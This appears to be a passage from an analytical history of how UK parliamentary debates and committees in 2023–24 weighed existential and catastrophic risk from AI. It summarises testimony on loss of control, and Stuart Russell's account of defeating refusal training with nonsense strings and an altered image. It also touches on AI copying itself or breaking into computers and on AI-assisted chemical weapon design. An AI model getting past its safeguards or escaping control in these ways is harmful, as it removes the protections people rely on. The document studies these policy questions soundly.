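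Her inquiry was to look three years ahead, while Fairfax's experts were talking about five to twenty years, so both could have been right. Her objection was about where to direct attention, which is a reasonable concern for a committee with limited time, but she gave no reason to think that the longer-term warnings were false. Later in her speech she mentioned the danger of "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control", which is close to what the people she called scaremongers feared.

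Stowell also remarked how convenient it was for the "big tech bros" that so few people understood AI. Half an hour later, Fairfax turned the suspicion on people who dismissed the danger, saying they were "transparently just talking their own commercial and corporate book". Commercial interest can't explain all of the scepticism, since the heads of several leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, or all of the warnings, since Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely. Stowell was the only earlier speaker to have complained of scaremongering, and she did not appear to favour the companies.

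Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, said that he did not "wholly agree" with Hinton that generative AI was an existential threat. He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. This is a reason to expect that AI could not do without humans for some time, since a machine that designed a new weapon or a better chip would still need laboratories, factories and suppliers run by people. But an AI could do a lot of damage by using human institutions rather than replacing them. Giddens expected people and machines to merge progressively, and did "not see much of a way back".

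Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, had served on the Lords committee that set superintelligence aside in 2018. The day before the debate, he had listened to a podcast, *The AI Dilemma*, and was alarmed to hear that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction through failure to control AI. But he did not share "that alarmist approach". He saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems designed for a single task, and said that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved".

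The researchers he had just cited were worried about losing control of systems more capable than those of 2023, so his argument that nobody had built such systems yet does not answer their concern. The "focus" was also shifting, since companies such as OpenAI had made general AI their stated aim.

The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate included a sample of ChatGPT's writing to show peers what the program could do. In it, ChatGPT wrote that "true general AI remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". St John, or somebody helping him, probably took the wording of his reassurance about general AI from this sample.

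Skidelsky, a crossbench economic historian, is the hardest of the doubters to classify. He read from the March open letter that called for a pause, and described its organisers' proposals for audits, regulators and limits on computing power as "very sensible and very difficult". Then he said, "I do not quite buy the story of all those repentant Frankensteins." He did not explain the remark, but he probably distrusted technology leaders who warned about machines they were still building. That is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, whom Skidelsky had named as a signatory, but it has little bearing on whether the machines are dangerous.

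Skidelsky saw two obstacles to acting on the letter. Countries had not agreed on what counted as good or bad AI, and no state would stop funding AI that promised it a military advantage. Nobody pauses halfway through a race like that, he said, so "the race itself has to stop". He and Watson largely agreed on this, although one thought the singularity inevitable and the other doubted the people predicting disaster.

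### Rees, Anderson and disasters people would survive

Rees, an astronomer, differed from Fairfax, even though he had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He said that the year's headlines about human extinction "may be scaremongering", but he was certain that misuse or malfunction of AI could threaten society "on the scale of a pandemic".

He worried less about a superintelligence taking over than about people relying on AI to run connected networks such as the electricity grid, satellite navigation and the internet. In his scenario, one of these networks fails. Pumps, payment systems and mobile phones stop working without power, and the engineers who should repair the grid cannot reach one another. The breakdown spreads to other countries. Millions might die, but humanity would recover, so this is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

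Rees's scenario required fewer assumptions than Fairfax's. It does not depend on anyone building a superhuman machine or on a machine having goals. Networks already fail without AI, and a fault in a widely used program can spread faster than people can correct it.

He wanted companies to test new algorithms thoroughly before wide use, as drug companies test new drugs. Testing works better against the danger he described than against Cohen's, because a faulty grid controller would not deliberately behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Testing would still miss some failures, since two systems can each pass alone but go wrong once connected. He also feared that multinational companies would avoid rules on AI by moving between countries, as they did to avoid tax.

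Rees said that "the jury is out" on whether machines would have wide-ranging superhuman intelligence, and on whether to worry more about bugs or about "being outsmarted". The table lists him as a borderline doubter because he thought a takeover was the less pressing danger but did not rule it out.

Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a crossbencher who had just reviewed the law on surveillance, gave the most concrete example in the debate. Drug researchers use AI to design molecules and public toxicity data to discard the poisonous ones. Somebody who wanted a nerve agent could use the same model and data to look for poisonous molecules instead. Anderson said a recent paper, published "after some agonising", had shown it was feasible to find several unknown chemical weapons this way with little more than a computer and an internet connection.

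Anderson acknowledged that some of the molecules would turn out to be harmless and that an attacker would still have to make the others. A nerve agent also doesn't spread from person to person like a virus, so even a successful attack would kill people in only one place, and Anderson did not claim otherwise. He used the example to argue that the intelligence agencies needed AI too, and asked for a bill to relax some of the rules on how they use large sets of data.

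### Jokes about the House

The most widely reported line was a joke by Lord Londesborough, a crossbencher. He said that AI would soon be able to write his speeches in his style and deliver them in his voice, and asked whether peers found it exciting or alarming that "Peerbots" with more knowledge and lower running costs might replace them. A few peers chuckled, according to the Press Association report carried by LBC, *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’* (2023).

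Londesborough used his joke about the House to bring up as many as 5 million workers who might face the same prospect within ten years. Other peers joked about their own work and colleagues. Colville read out a paragraph that ChatGPT had written for him and called it "a frighteningly good start". Chartres, a former Bishop of London, described robot clergy, including a "feeble Protestant version called BlessU-2", and a Californian church of AI that had closed and liquidated its funds. Watson said that reading about the singularity had got him through most Shadow Cabinet meetings.

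Nobody treated extinction as funny, and nobody brought up *The Terminator*, which Stephen Metcalfe had mentioned in January. Ravensdale came closest to lightening the subject when, replying to the debate, he said he had explained the good and bad sides of AI to his eight-year-old, who answered, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy. I think we would be all right." He suggested that the House reflect on this.

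In its report of the debate, LBC put Londesborough's bots in the headline and quoted Fairfax on "catastrophic loss of life" much further down. The UK Parliament's own summary, *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), quotes Ravensdale on economic upheaval, Londesborough on growth and the minister on "guardrails", but does not mention extinction.

### Clement-Jones and the minister

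Clement-Jones, winding up for the Liberal Democrats, said that the prime minister seemed to "oscillate between various narratives". He said that Sunak's government had published a White Paper that relied almost entirely on voluntary regulation, and "shortly thereafter he talks about AI as an existential risk". Bassam made a similar complaint for Labour, saying Sunak had "had to change tack" and asking where he would end up.

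The charge was partly fair. The White Paper had mentioned existential risk, so the subject was not new when Sunak took it up. But he had made far more of it since May without changing the plan for regulation, and ministers had not explained why rules written for a "low probability" risk still suited one that now justified a world summit. As in June, Clement-Jones used the inconsistency to argue for stronger rules, but he did not say how seriously he took the risk himself.

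Viscount Camrose, replying for the government, said that some risks were "difficult to quantify and measure", such as "the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger". He said the government needed to consider such risks carefully and address them "where appropriate". He added that it was speeding up work on the White Paper's central functions, which would let it identify, monitor and respond to risks, including the "existential risks" that Fairfax had raised and the "biosecurity risks" that Camrose said Anderson had mentioned.

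Anderson had talked about nerve agents, which are chemical weapons, and had not mentioned biology. But the White Paper had paired existential risks from AGI with "AI biosecurity risks", and Camrose, or the officials who briefed him, probably reused its wording to answer both speeches. His promise was not new either, since ministers had said in March that a central team would monitor these risks. Fairfax got a minister to repeat the commitment and to say that the work was going faster.

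Camrose did not repeat "low probability", though. Calling the risk hard to measure was more cautious than calling it unlikely, and closer to Ravensdale's view. But he also described the warnings from AI pioneers as "stark", "however uncertain they may be". That was milder than his answer to Lord Reid a month earlier that "the risk is there".

Camrose still went further than Paul Scully, his colleague in the same department, who had spoken only of "unique risks" and "frontier systems" in the Commons on 29 June. Camrose used the words "existential" and "super-intelligence" and said that humanity might be in danger, although, like Scully, he avoided "extinction". Part of the difference may be personal, since Scully had publicly complained about "Terminator-style" warnings. Camrose also had more to answer, because Fairfax had given almost a whole speech to the subject and twelve other members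 had at least touched on it, while in the Commons Alex Davies-Jones had raised it with Scully in a single phrase.

Camrose did not respond to the charge that Sunak kept changing his story. Camrose also did not answer Clement-Jones's question about whether the government agreed that it needed to regulate before anyone built artificial general intelligence.

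## August 2023: the science committee lists extinction as its twelfth challenge

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed an interim report on AI on 19 July, five days before the Lords debate, and published it on 31 August, during MPs' summer break. By then it had questioned 24 witnesses. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph of the report's introduction, a bland account of AI's "far-reaching implications for society". The members said so in the next paragraph and offered it as evidence that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute" for the usual way of doing things.

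Eight of the eleven members attended the meeting on 19 July. They included Tracey Crouch and Katherine Fletcher, who had pursued Michael Cohen's argument about extinction, and Stephen Metcalfe, who had called it unrealistic. Aaron Bell, who had raised the best objection to it, was absent. Greg Clark proposed the draft as chair, and the members agreed to all 124 paragraphs without a recorded vote. They may all have been content with the passage on extinction, or may have thought it too cautious to be worth opposing.

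### The twelve challenges

The main chapter sets out twelve challenges for the government to address:

1. Bias: AI can repeat the prejudices in the data it learns from.
2. Privacy: AI can identify people and use information about them in ways they do not want.
3. Misrepresentation: people can use AI to fake what somebody said or did.
4. Access to data: few organisations hold the huge datasets that powerful AI needs.
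5. Access to compute: few organisations can afford the computing power.
6. Black box: some systems cannot explain their results.
7. Open source: publishing a system's code helps outsiders inspect it, but keeping it private may make harms easier to regulate.
8. Copyright: some systems use other people's work.
9. Liability: the law must settle who pays when someone uses AI to do harm.
10. Employment: AI will change or remove jobs.
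11. International coordination: countries need to develop their rules together.
12. The "existential challenge".

The committee stated the first eleven challenges in its own voice, including forecasts such as that AI "will disrupt the jobs that people do". But the twelfth begins, "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", and continues, "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security".

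"Some people" is an understatement for a group that included the chair of the government's own taskforce and the heads of three leading AI companies. "Major threat to human life" is also vague, since it could describe a virus that killed fifty million people or one that killed everybody.

The White Paper had called existential risks improbable, but an improbable disaster is still possible, so the condition "if that is a possibility" was already met. By the committee's own reasoning, the country already needed the protections the committee went on to mention.

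But those protections were for national security, which is a different subject. A threat to national security usually involves an enemy, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. That fits the danger of people using AI to design weapons better than it fits Cohen's warning, because a company with no hostile intentions could build the machine he described. The security services know how to look for someone buying the ingredients of a nerve agent, but judging whether a training method is safe is a different job. On 4 July Sunak had told Clark that national security risks were separate from the other kinds he listed, including existential risk, but the committee put the two together a fortnight later.

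The committee listed the existential challenge last but gave it six paragraphs of discussion, as many as it gave privacy and more than it gave any other challenge.

### Paragraphs 82 to 88

The discussion begins with "the international security implications" of AI and "debates over existential risks", as though these were a single topic. Its first source is Ian Hogarth, who had written in the *Financial Times* in April that "God-like AI" might be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could cause the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

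The committee next wrote that Matt Clifford, the government adviser, had said "such a prospect would soon be realistic", where the prospect was the destruction of the human race. Yet it then quoted Clifford as saying that AI "could kill many humans, not all humans" within two years. He was describing a catastrophic risk and explicitly said it was not extinction. His words contradict the claim the committee attributed to him, and none of the eight members had the passage corrected.

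Paragraph 83 summarises the written evidence of Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange on new weapons, accidental escalation and nuclear deterrence. Paragraph 84 cites Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, who had told a Lords committee in June that AI was "the future of defence capability" and that Britain needed to be at the forefront of it. He did not expect it to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had. His remarks concern military advantage and seem relevant to human survival only because a race for such advantage was one of the things Michael Osborne feared.

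Paragraph 85 refers only briefly to the extinction statement. The committee mentioned "existential risks" that researchers and developers had highlighted in May, and added that people disagreed about whether they were realistic. It gave the statement's title in a footnote but did not quote the statement's single sentence or name anyone who had signed it.

The committee turned next to Osborne and Cohen, more than halfway through its discussion. It reported Osborne's belief that "such predictions could come to pass", although he had given his evidence four months before the statement appeared. It cited both men mainly for their ideas on how countries might cooperate: Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons and Cohen's example of a button on Mars. Citing an article in *Vox*, it then noted that agreeing on the danger and inspecting one another's AI would be difficult both diplomatically and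 technically.

The committee left out Cohen's explanation of why a capable machine might turn against people, his doubts about testing, and his proposal to ban one class of algorithm. A minister who read only these paragraphs would have learned that serious people were worried and seen some ways people might misuse AI as a weapon, but would not have learned how a machine might escape human control, which Cohen had come to explain.

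Paragraph 87 cites three sources for the other side. The first is the White Paper, whose phrase "high impact but low probability" is hardly an objection, since ministers were accepting that the risk existed. The second is Joelle Pineau, vice-president of AI research at Meta, who had complained that a focus on AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. The third is Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, who had written that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is".

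Pineau's point, like Baroness Stowell's in the Lords, was about attention, and it could be correct even if the danger is real. Heaven's joke is good, but it is a poor test of whether the danger is real, because plenty of things that once sounded like bad science fiction, including the atomic bomb, turned out to be true. His remark dates from 29 May, the day before the extinction statement, so it cannot have been a reply.

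The committee had better objections in its own records, such as Bell's comparison with the false alarm over CERN. Osborne had said that superhuman AI was not an immediate prospect, and the committee quoted him early in the report as saying that current systems were "very far from human-level intelligence". It also quoted Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor, on how much messier the health service is than a board game. An AI that has trouble with hospital records would presumably also find it hard to take control from humans. The committee could have set this argument about how soon the danger might arrive against Hogarth's warning, but put it in a chapter on AI's capabilities.

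In paragraph 88, the committee asked the government to address "each of the twelve challenges", at home and abroad. It made no recommendation about existential risk in particular and did not decide which side was right.

### Why the government's advisers came first

The committee named Osborne, one of its January witnesses, first in its discussions of bias and of the black box. In its discussion of extinction, which he and his fellow witness Cohen had themselves brought to the inquiry, it mentioned them after two men who worked for the government.

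The committee may have been following ministers when it listed extinction. On 29 June Clark gave the Commons his own list of challenges, which did not include catastrophe, and three weeks later his committee agreed a list that did. Apart from its own witnesses' evidence, everything the committee cited on existential risk dates from between 29 March and 29 June. The January hearing alone might not have been enough to put existential risk on the list.

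But it seems more likely that MPs and ministers were both reacting to the same public argument than that the committee was copying the prime minister. Sunak had used the phrase "existential risk" in answer to Clark on 4 July. The committee quoted that session four times, on tutoring, social upheaval, legislation and an international agency for AI, but never on existential risk, which it presumably would have done if it were copying him. Hogarth had also published his warning about two months before the government appointed him. The committee seems to have picked the people whom ministers would find hardest to dismiss.

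Clark more or less made that case in PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*. He recalled that one of the government's advisers had said AI could threaten many lives within two years, and argued that "if the government's adviser says that", nobody could say "we'll worry about it in the long term". Two months earlier he had complained to the House about talk of AI "killing many humans in the next couple of years", almost certainly the same forecast he was now using to demand action.

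Clark had not necessarily come to believe the prediction. A minister whose adviser predicts mass deaths should either act or explain why the adviser is wrong, and an MP can insist on that without taking a view on the prediction. But Clifford had since said that the headlines did not reflect his views, and Clark did not mention this in the remarks *PoliticsHome* quoted.

### Paragraph 16

The committee gave its own view of AI much earlier in the report, in paragraph 16. It rejected the idea that AI was magic or could produce "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It called AI "akin to other technologies", in that humans instruct it and use what it produces. It cited no source for this and later repeated it among its formal conclusions.

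If that is right, Hogarth's warning seems to mistake what kind of thing AI is, because a force beyond human control would have to make its own decisions. The committee itself stated that AI was a tool, then reported 66 paragraphs later that some people thought otherwise, and did not try to reconcile the two passages.

The committee did not limit its statement in paragraph 16 to current systems, but it could be read as a description of AI in 2023, whereas Hogarth was writing about the future. Even as a description of 2023, it was only partly true. ChatGPT did little besides answer the questions people typed, and most of the systems the committee had heard about sorted scans or recommended drugs. But a driverless car decides for itself when to brake, and the committee hoped in paragraph 39 that AI would help bring such cars into use.

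Paragraph 16 also combines ideas that have little to do with one another. A chess program, for example, makes decisions without being sentient. The reminder that "humans instruct a model or tool" misses the point of Cohen's warning, because Cohen had assumed that humans would give the instructions. Jen Gennai of Google had missed the same point in February.

### A bill and a wider summit

The committee's most important recommendation was a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the November King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session. Ministers had said in the White Paper that they expected eventually to require regulators to "have due regard" to its five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge a decision. The committee wanted at least that duty put into law. It warned that after the coming general election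 no new act was likely before late 2025, by which time the European Union's AI law might have become the standard everywhere.

The committee based its case for the bill on Britain's competitive position and a promise ministers had already made, not on the risk of extinction. The bill would also have done little to reduce that risk. It would have given existing regulators a duty to consider safety, but they oversee areas such as banking, broadcasting and medicines, and none was responsible for checking a powerful new model before a company trained or released it. The committee did ask for a "gap analysis" of the regulators' powers, which might have exposed this problem.

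The committee also had a stronger argument for haste, which follows from paragraphs 82 and 105 of its report, but did not make it. Clifford's two years would run out in June 2025, and if Parliament missed its chance to legislate, a law would come some months after that. On the committee's own evidence, AI might therefore be able to help kill a great many people before Britain had any statute on it.

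The committee rejected a pause in building the most powerful AI systems, the best-known demand of people who feared extinction. It was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable", a judgement about whether governments could enforce one, and did not discuss whether an enforceable pause would be a good idea. It wanted ministers to speed up regulation instead, and reminded them that leading companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors.

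The committee welcomed the summit but wanted all twelve challenges to form the basis of the discussions. In doing so, it was resisting the government's new emphasis. The government had announced a meeting about "the most significant risks from AI", and an agenda that gave equal time to copyright, liability and access to data would have left much less time for those risks.

The committee asked ministers to invite "as wide a range of countries as possible", and to set up a separate forum in which democracies could protect one another from enemies who might use AI against them. The first suggestion suits extinction risk quite well, for the reason Cohen's button on Mars illustrates. The second deals with hostile governments and criminals, and would have been of little use against a machine that its own makers could not control.

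### How Clark and the press presented the list

In most of his other comments, Clark was calmer than in his *PoliticsHome* interview. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, he warned of risks to "long-established and cherished rights", from privacy to national security. He did not mention a threat to human life, though the release included the twelfth challenge. Newton (2023), in *Government urged to address AI ‘risks’ to avoid ‘spooking’ public*, reported that he also said no one risk was a priority and that they "all have to be addressed together". He was concerned that people "spooked by AI" might stand in the way of its benefits.

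Reporters emphasised different parts of the committee's list of twelve challenges. TechRound, a British business site, said MPs wanted the threat to humanity to be "a focus of any government", which the committee had not asked for. Cozier (2023), in *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*, put extinction in the headline but mentioned the challenge only briefly in the article. IET's *UK must regulate AI or risk falling behind, MPs warn* focused on the bill and the competition from Europe. *PoliticsHome* described the twelfth challenge as a threat "in the long-run", a phrase the committee had not used and an attitude that Clark rejected further down the same page.

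Newton's article and the IET's also called the committee's members "ministers" at one point. Readers who took this literally would have thought the government was criticising itself.

By the end of the Bletchley summit, Clark had changed his emphasis. The August list had not given any challenge priority, but in a statement on 2 November, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he said that existential risk was "just one of the 12" challenges and that ministers must address "here-and-now issues as a priority". The change probably came more from seeing the government spend two days on frontier AI, while it still owed him a reply about the other challenges, than from a change of mind about the danger.

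### The government's reply

The government's response was late. Mondaq's *UK AI regulation government report highlights 12 challenges with AI* gave the deadline as 31 October, but the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the response on 16 November.

Ministers said they agreed with all twelve challenges, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Agreeing with the twelfth committed them to very little, because the challenge was only that some people think AI is a major threat to human life. Viscount Camrose had already gone further in the Lords.

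Neither Wiggin nor Bristows' *AI Governance Update* reports a separate government promise about existential risk, but both describe measures that could cover it. The government was setting up a central team to monitor AI risks, as it had promised in March, and had turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute that would work on advanced systems. It would also attend further summits in South Korea and France. Most of these measures followed from the White Paper or the summit, so the committee could claim little credit for them. Bristows thought that much of the government's response repeated earlier announcements.

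The committee may have had more effect on what ministers disclosed about the taskforce. In July it understood that the first £100 million would be spent on infrastructure and buying AI for public services, and it asked for the taskforce's members and terms of reference. On the day the report came out, a government spokesperson described the same £100 million as "more funding dedicated to AI safety than any other government in the world". In its November response, the government confirmed the members and the terms, which by then were about safety.

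Ministers also responded to the complaint that they were neglecting present harms. They said that foundation models or frontier AI caused or worsened many of the challenges, such as bias, liability and copyright, which implied that work on frontier AI would help with the rest of the list. This is partly true, because an institute that learns to look inside a large model may find bias there as well as danger. But it would do nothing for a person unfairly rejected by a simple recruitment program, or for a musician who wanted payment for the use of their work.

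The government rejected the call for legislation. The King's Speech of 7 November had contained no AI bill, an omission Clark called "disappointing", according to The Independent. In the formal response, ministers said that they did not want to rush to legislate and would first learn more about AI's capabilities and risks. They promised an update in their response to the White Paper consultation, which they expected to give by the end of the year.

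Michelle Donelan, back as science secretary, defended this to the committee on 13 December. She accepted that every government would "have to legislate eventually", but she wanted "a full handle on exactly what the risks are" first. When Clark pointed out that the White Paper had said regulators would need a legal duty, she replied that it would be "very peculiar" to pass "a one-clause Bill on just that aspect of AI", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

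This was a reasonable position on rules for frontier models, because in 2023 nobody knew which tests a law should require, and a bad test might reassure people about a dangerous system. It was a weaker reason to delay the duty on regulators, because ministers had written the five principles in March and had already asked regulators to apply them.

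## Autumn 2023: three other committees weigh catastrophe against present harms

Three more select committees considered AI before the Bletchley summit and in the weeks after it. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee studied large language models, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee spent an afternoon on AI and diplomacy, and a temporary Lords committee examined AI in weapons. In January, witnesses had raised the risk of extinction with the science committee. By the autumn, committee members were asking about it themselves, though seldom for long.

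### Three years ahead

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who had complained of "scaremongering" in July, chaired the inquiry into language models. The official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, describes the inquiry as examining what needed to happen "over the next 1–3 years". At the first public hearing on 12 September, Stowell told witnesses that the committee wanted to look at "the here and now", according to the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

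Even with that limit, the committee could have asked what Britain should do within three years about a danger that might be ten years away, since safety research and treaties take a long time.

Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce, thought AI was "underhyped". He said the computing power available to a single model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow another million-fold in the next. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion over ten years.

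In April, Hogarth had written that such AI might destroy the human race. When Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked about his taskforce, he talked about cyber-attacks and biological attacks, and said national security came first because "focus matters". Harding thought the taskforce was too narrow. She pointed out that its advisory board had no ethicist, and asked how it would protect vulnerable people in everyday life.

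### "Limited" or "existential"

On 19 September Stowell opened a session on risk by asking Phil Blunsom whether language models presented "limited risk or existential risk". Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, took existential risk to mean extinction and limited risk to mean "anything less than that" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023, transcript).

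Under those definitions, a war that killed a billion people would count as a limited risk. The choice Stowell offered left out the disasters in between, including the biological attacks that worried Hogarth.

Blunsom put language models in the limited category. He saw no strong existential risk from them that would call for a national response like the one to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, "would not completely disagree", at least about the models of 2023. He thought they were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence, and that they mainly lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to prepare, and he could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20.

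The two professors could agree because Stowell had asked about language models. Their answers left open what AI in general might do.

Stowell stayed on the subject, saying the committee found it hard "to get a hand around it". She asked whether long-term planning was what made a risk existential. Russell said such planning was one way for a system to achieve objectives people did not want. He said a machine that pursued its objective to the logical conclusion might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere or change the planet's temperature to suit itself.

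He also described a danger that didn't require any single machine to be superhuman. Fairly simple learning programs that set market prices will learn to keep them high without communicating with one another. AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might likewise make Western countries and China gradually more hostile, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port told him, "You said all that with a smile on your face ..."

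The pricing programs are good evidence that separate systems can produce a harmful result nobody designed. But those programs bring in more money when prices rise, and Russell did not explain what would reward a chatbot for making nations hostile.

Russell was more precise about planning. AlphaGo, which beats the best human players of the board game Go, might look 60 or more moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan in layers, deciding first to attend a House of Lords committee and only later which foot to move first. Russell said nobody really knew how to give machines this ability, and that it would make them far more useful and far more dangerous. In June Greg Clark had complained that talk of catastrophe ran ahead of "any known pathway". Russell had at least named a missing step that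 people could watch for.

Harding then asked to "bring us back to the more immediate risks". Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said AI had so far increased the danger of cyber-attacks by a small to moderate amount. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation, said a campaign like the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016 for at least $10 million might now cost about $1,000.

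Asked about immediate risks, Russell returned to the problem of controlling AI. Developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, he said, by in effect telling them "Bad dog" when they misbehaved. His group had defeated this training with a string of unintelligible text and with an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower. He compared AI with nuclear power, where a company must show in advance that its design is extremely unlikely to fail, and doubted that AI developers could guarantee even that their models would not copy themselves. He wanted regulators to recall any system that copied itself, broke into another computer or advised terrorists on biological weapons.

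Such a rule would apply to the models of 2023 and also reduce the longer-term danger, because a machine trying to escape human control might well copy itself or break into other computers. One law could therefore address some present and some future risks, although members had treated the two as competing for their time.

### The report of February 2024

The committee heard 41 witnesses and published its report on 2 February 2024. For most security risks it borrowed the scale of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. It treated existential risk separately. The main judgements in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) were these:

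| Kind of risk | How the committee defined it | How likely it thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Effects from "minor" to "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths | Likely within three years |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage | Not likely within three years, but possible |
| Existential | "A global threat to human life" | Almost certainly not within three years, and very probably not within ten |

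A thousand deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe in the AI debate, where the word more often refers to pandemics and wars. A bad industrial accident could reach it. The committee thought even a disaster of that size unlikely within three years, which makes its reassurance about catastrophic risk stronger than it looks.

It still took catastrophic risk seriously and described three plausible routes to catastrophe: the release of a biological or chemical agent, much more destructive cyber-weapons, and the sudden failure of an AI system that helped run water, gas or electricity supplies. It found evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, though an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

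Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for such disasters. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe, with warning signs, "as an immediate priority". It also went further than ministers by calling for compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and said that relying on a few companies' voluntary promises would be "naïve".

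The committee explained loss of control more clearly than the science committee had in August. In its basic scenario, governments and companies build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain an advantage. People then hand over decisions they no longer understand, or the AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

The committee called existential risk a "remote chance" and thought it "highly likely" that no such disaster would happen within ten years. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which a remote chance is at most 5% and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%. If the committee was using that scale, it was allowing a 10 to 20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade, which is far more than remote. It probably did not mean anything so exact, but readers could not tell from these phrases how worried to be.

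The evidence also supports the three-year judgement better than the ten-year one. Blunsom and Russell agreed that the models of 2023 lacked the necessary abilities. For the longer period, the committee cited surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who said that existing abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. It quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out the colleagues who thought it might be five. The committee also found that nobody could say what the warning signs of a sudden leap in capability would be, which gave it less reason to be confident that no such leap would come.

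In their conclusion on existential risk, the members hoped that concern would decline as people understood the technology better, and said the government had "a duty to monitor all eventualities". They were blunter in their summary, where they called such concerns "exaggerated" and said these "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

The committee thought the government was already distracted, writing that its focus had "skewed too far towards a narrow view of AI safety". It asked for more attention to near-term risks and a more positive account of the opportunities. It worried most that Britain would fall behind other countries and come to depend on foreign technology companies. That is a reason to spend more on computing power and university research, as the committee wanted.

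The committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, the computer scientist whose judgement the Lords had relied on when they set superintelligence aside in 2018. Griffiths later recalled that Wooldridge had urged members at the outset to focus on the positive side, and Griffiths had told them he disagreed.

### Seven paragraphs out of 259

The House debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. In that debate, recorded in Hansard as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the most direct attack on the report's treatment of existential risk. He noted that the committee had spent "seven paragraphs out of 259" on it, and inferred that members had not taken it very seriously.

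His count was right, but it is a crude measure. The science committee had given the subject a larger share of its report but explained it less well. The Communications and Digital Committee wrote another 13 paragraphs on catastrophic risk, some of them about AI that might improve and copy itself.

Strasburger's objection to the time frame was better. He said that ruling out disaster for three years was no comfort to people who hoped to live longer than that, though he did not mention that the committee had also made a judgement about ten years. He was "not happy to rely on hope", because nobody gets a second chance after extinction. He had asked Geoffrey Hinton for the good news, and Hinton had replied, "It's a good time to be 76." Strasburger distinguished the misuse of AI, which strict international rules might reduce, from loss of control over it, to which he saw no obvious answer.

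Two Labour peers took a similar view. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, said that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and that even a danger that was not imminent needed a regulatory response. Griffiths, who compared himself to Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, welcomed Strasburger's tone. He recalled Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project once Germany was no longer trying to build one, and hoped that people working in AI would speak out in the same way.

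Stowell had opened the debate by saying that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation". She thought the greatest danger was missing the opportunities. Viscount Camrose, now in opposition, called Strasburger's and Griffiths's speeches part of "a very good corrective", but he singled out deliberate misuse, which was not Strasburger's main concern.

Strasburger asked what the government was doing about the risk that humans would lose control of AI and die out. Lord Vallance of Balham, the former chief scientific adviser, answered as science minister. He said experts strongly disagreed. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Hinton, who thought it was time to confront the danger, and placed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind between them. He said a central team was monitoring AI risks and would have to consider, in the long term, whether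 "autonomous harm" might emerge and how soon.

The White Paper had promised a monitoring team 20 months earlier. Elsewhere in his speech, Vallance promised binding rules for the few companies building the most advanced AI, which might reduce the risk. But he presented them mainly as a way to build trust and did not offer them as an answer to Strasburger.

### Nick Bostrom at the Foreign Affairs Committee

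On 24 October 2023, eight days before the summit, four MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned four witnesses about AI and diplomacy. Their early questions were about whether AI could draft agreements or predict conflicts (*Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy*, 2023). Brendan O'Hara of the Scottish National Party asked whether AI might take over during a crisis "and get it disastrously wrong". Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, thought officials would let AI inform such decisions but probably not drive them.

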